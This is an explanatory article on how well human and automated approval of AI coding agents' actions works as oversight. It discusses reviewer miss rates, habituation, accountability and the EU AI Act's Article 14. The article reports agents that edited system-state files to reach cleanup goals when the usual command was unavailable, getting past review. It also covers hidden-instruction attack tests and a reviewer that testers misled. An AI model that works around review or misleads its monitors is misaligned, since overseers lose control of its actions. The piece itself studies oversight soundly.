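More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for a cleanup task wasn't available, agents often edited the files that record a system's state, which could have much the same effect. Auto mode missed 93% of the harmful actions in cleanup tasks. Exempting edits from review because the files are inside the project is a sorting error, since an edit isn't low-risk if the file controls something outside the project.

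Even among the 160 actions it saw, the reviewer blocked about 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts did not help distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that their requests were much more ambiguous than ordinary ones, so the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested the reviewer as it was in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic has since changed it. A person who saw only the command might do no better, because the missing detail was never in the user's request. The agent could often get that detail by asking one question before starting, such as "Which branches do you mean?" For vague requests, that is probably a better use of the user's attention than a series of approvals later.

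Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to run 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so we can't learn much about the reviewer from this result. Auto-review had a clearer effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

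Neither company says its reviewer can replace people in every case. Trębacz and colleagues say testers misled Auto-review, and that it can't be relied on to stop a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully.

An engineer who approves four changes a day to a system they know well has a better chance of noticing a problem than the testers in Anthropic's own experiment, who were answering a stream of routine prompts in a project that wasn't theirs. Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than those testers did, but nobody has measured how much better the engineer would do. Some users already reserve certain actions for a person. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto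 mode for most tasks but checks every action by hand when working on production systems. At Nuro and at the healthcare company Garner Health, engineers who otherwise rely on auto mode handle messages to other people themselves.

### Do fewer requests make approval a better safeguard?

The developers argue that frequent requests lead people to give up on reviewing them. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that allow far too much, or approve commands they don't understand. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python". Both companies have a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but the evidence on habituation and on how users bypass prompts supports their argument.

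Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that agents should save people's attention for decisions that need judgment, but they doubt that fewer requests will be enough, because in their view "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who lets an agent do the work gets less practice and gradually loses track of how the system fits together. When a rare dangerous request arrives, that developer may no longer be able to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as machines take over but still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

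They also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later agents will produce more of them. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not an observed effect. Much of their evidence for lost skills comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. No study they describe has followed approvers for months to see whether they get worse at catching harmful requests.

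One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow across many steps. Another objection is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that training on people's preferences can't be trusted if people prefer agents that make them less careful. The first reply is stronger, since the second applies only to training on preferences.

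If they are right about lost skills, a user who gets one question every 17 working days is at particular risk. Besides seeded tests, their remedies include having people regularly do the underlying task without AI and take turns reviewing. These measures take time, but a company that has cut daily approvals from three hours to 50 minutes has time for them.

Passi and Singh think the debate focuses too much on the moment of approval. Drawing on fieldwork that includes a computational biology laboratory, they divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing what it did. A person can step in usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it, so a stop button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

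Passi and Singh recommend that developers build better controls for setting an agent's limits in advance. Organizations that use agents should give overseers time, training and authority, and should obtain the right to inspect records after an incident. In the 200-action example, writing the rules is steering and the batch reviews are auditing, so the four approvals are a small part of the oversight. Passi and Singh's account explains why an approve button alone can fail even when the person pressing it is trying hard, but it is based on observation and doesn't show how much harm each kind of oversight prevents.

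### Decisions that need an accountable person

There is also a case for human approval even when an AI model would make fewer mistakes. Someone who loses a job or is refused medical treatment may reasonably want a person to explain the decision, listen to objections and answer for it if it was wrong. An AI model can produce an explanation, but it can't be held responsible in the same way.

This principle can lead to more mistakes. If a machine wrongly refuses 2 in 100 claims and people wrongly refuse 5, requiring a person to decide means three more wrong refusals per 100. A signature also doesn't guarantee accountability. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds, which puts a doctor's name on decisions that nobody made carefully. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in such positions, who take the blame for failures they had little power to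 prevent.

The argument supports requiring a person's approval only if that person has enough time, information and authority to refuse. For decisions that someone can correct later, such as a refused refund, it may be better to let the machine decide, name a person responsible for its rules, and let customers appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An appeal comes too late after a military strike or an operation on the wrong patient, so decisions about strikes and surgery need approval from an accountable person beforehand, even if a machine would be right slightly more often.

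### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to stop it and leave it in a safe state, which matters when an agent is halfway through moving a database.

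The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used, so sorting actions by risk could comply with the law. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, however accurate the system is. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

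Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias, but this awareness may not change many decisions. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, telling people that the AI had low confidence in a wrong prediction helped them only slightly.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days before that, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

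An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside these rules, because a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as one of the duties for a high-risk system, not as a reason to exempt it, so a company can't avoid the rules by adding an approver.

Proving that oversight is effective will be harder than proving that it exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards companies will be able to use to show that they comply with the rules for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.
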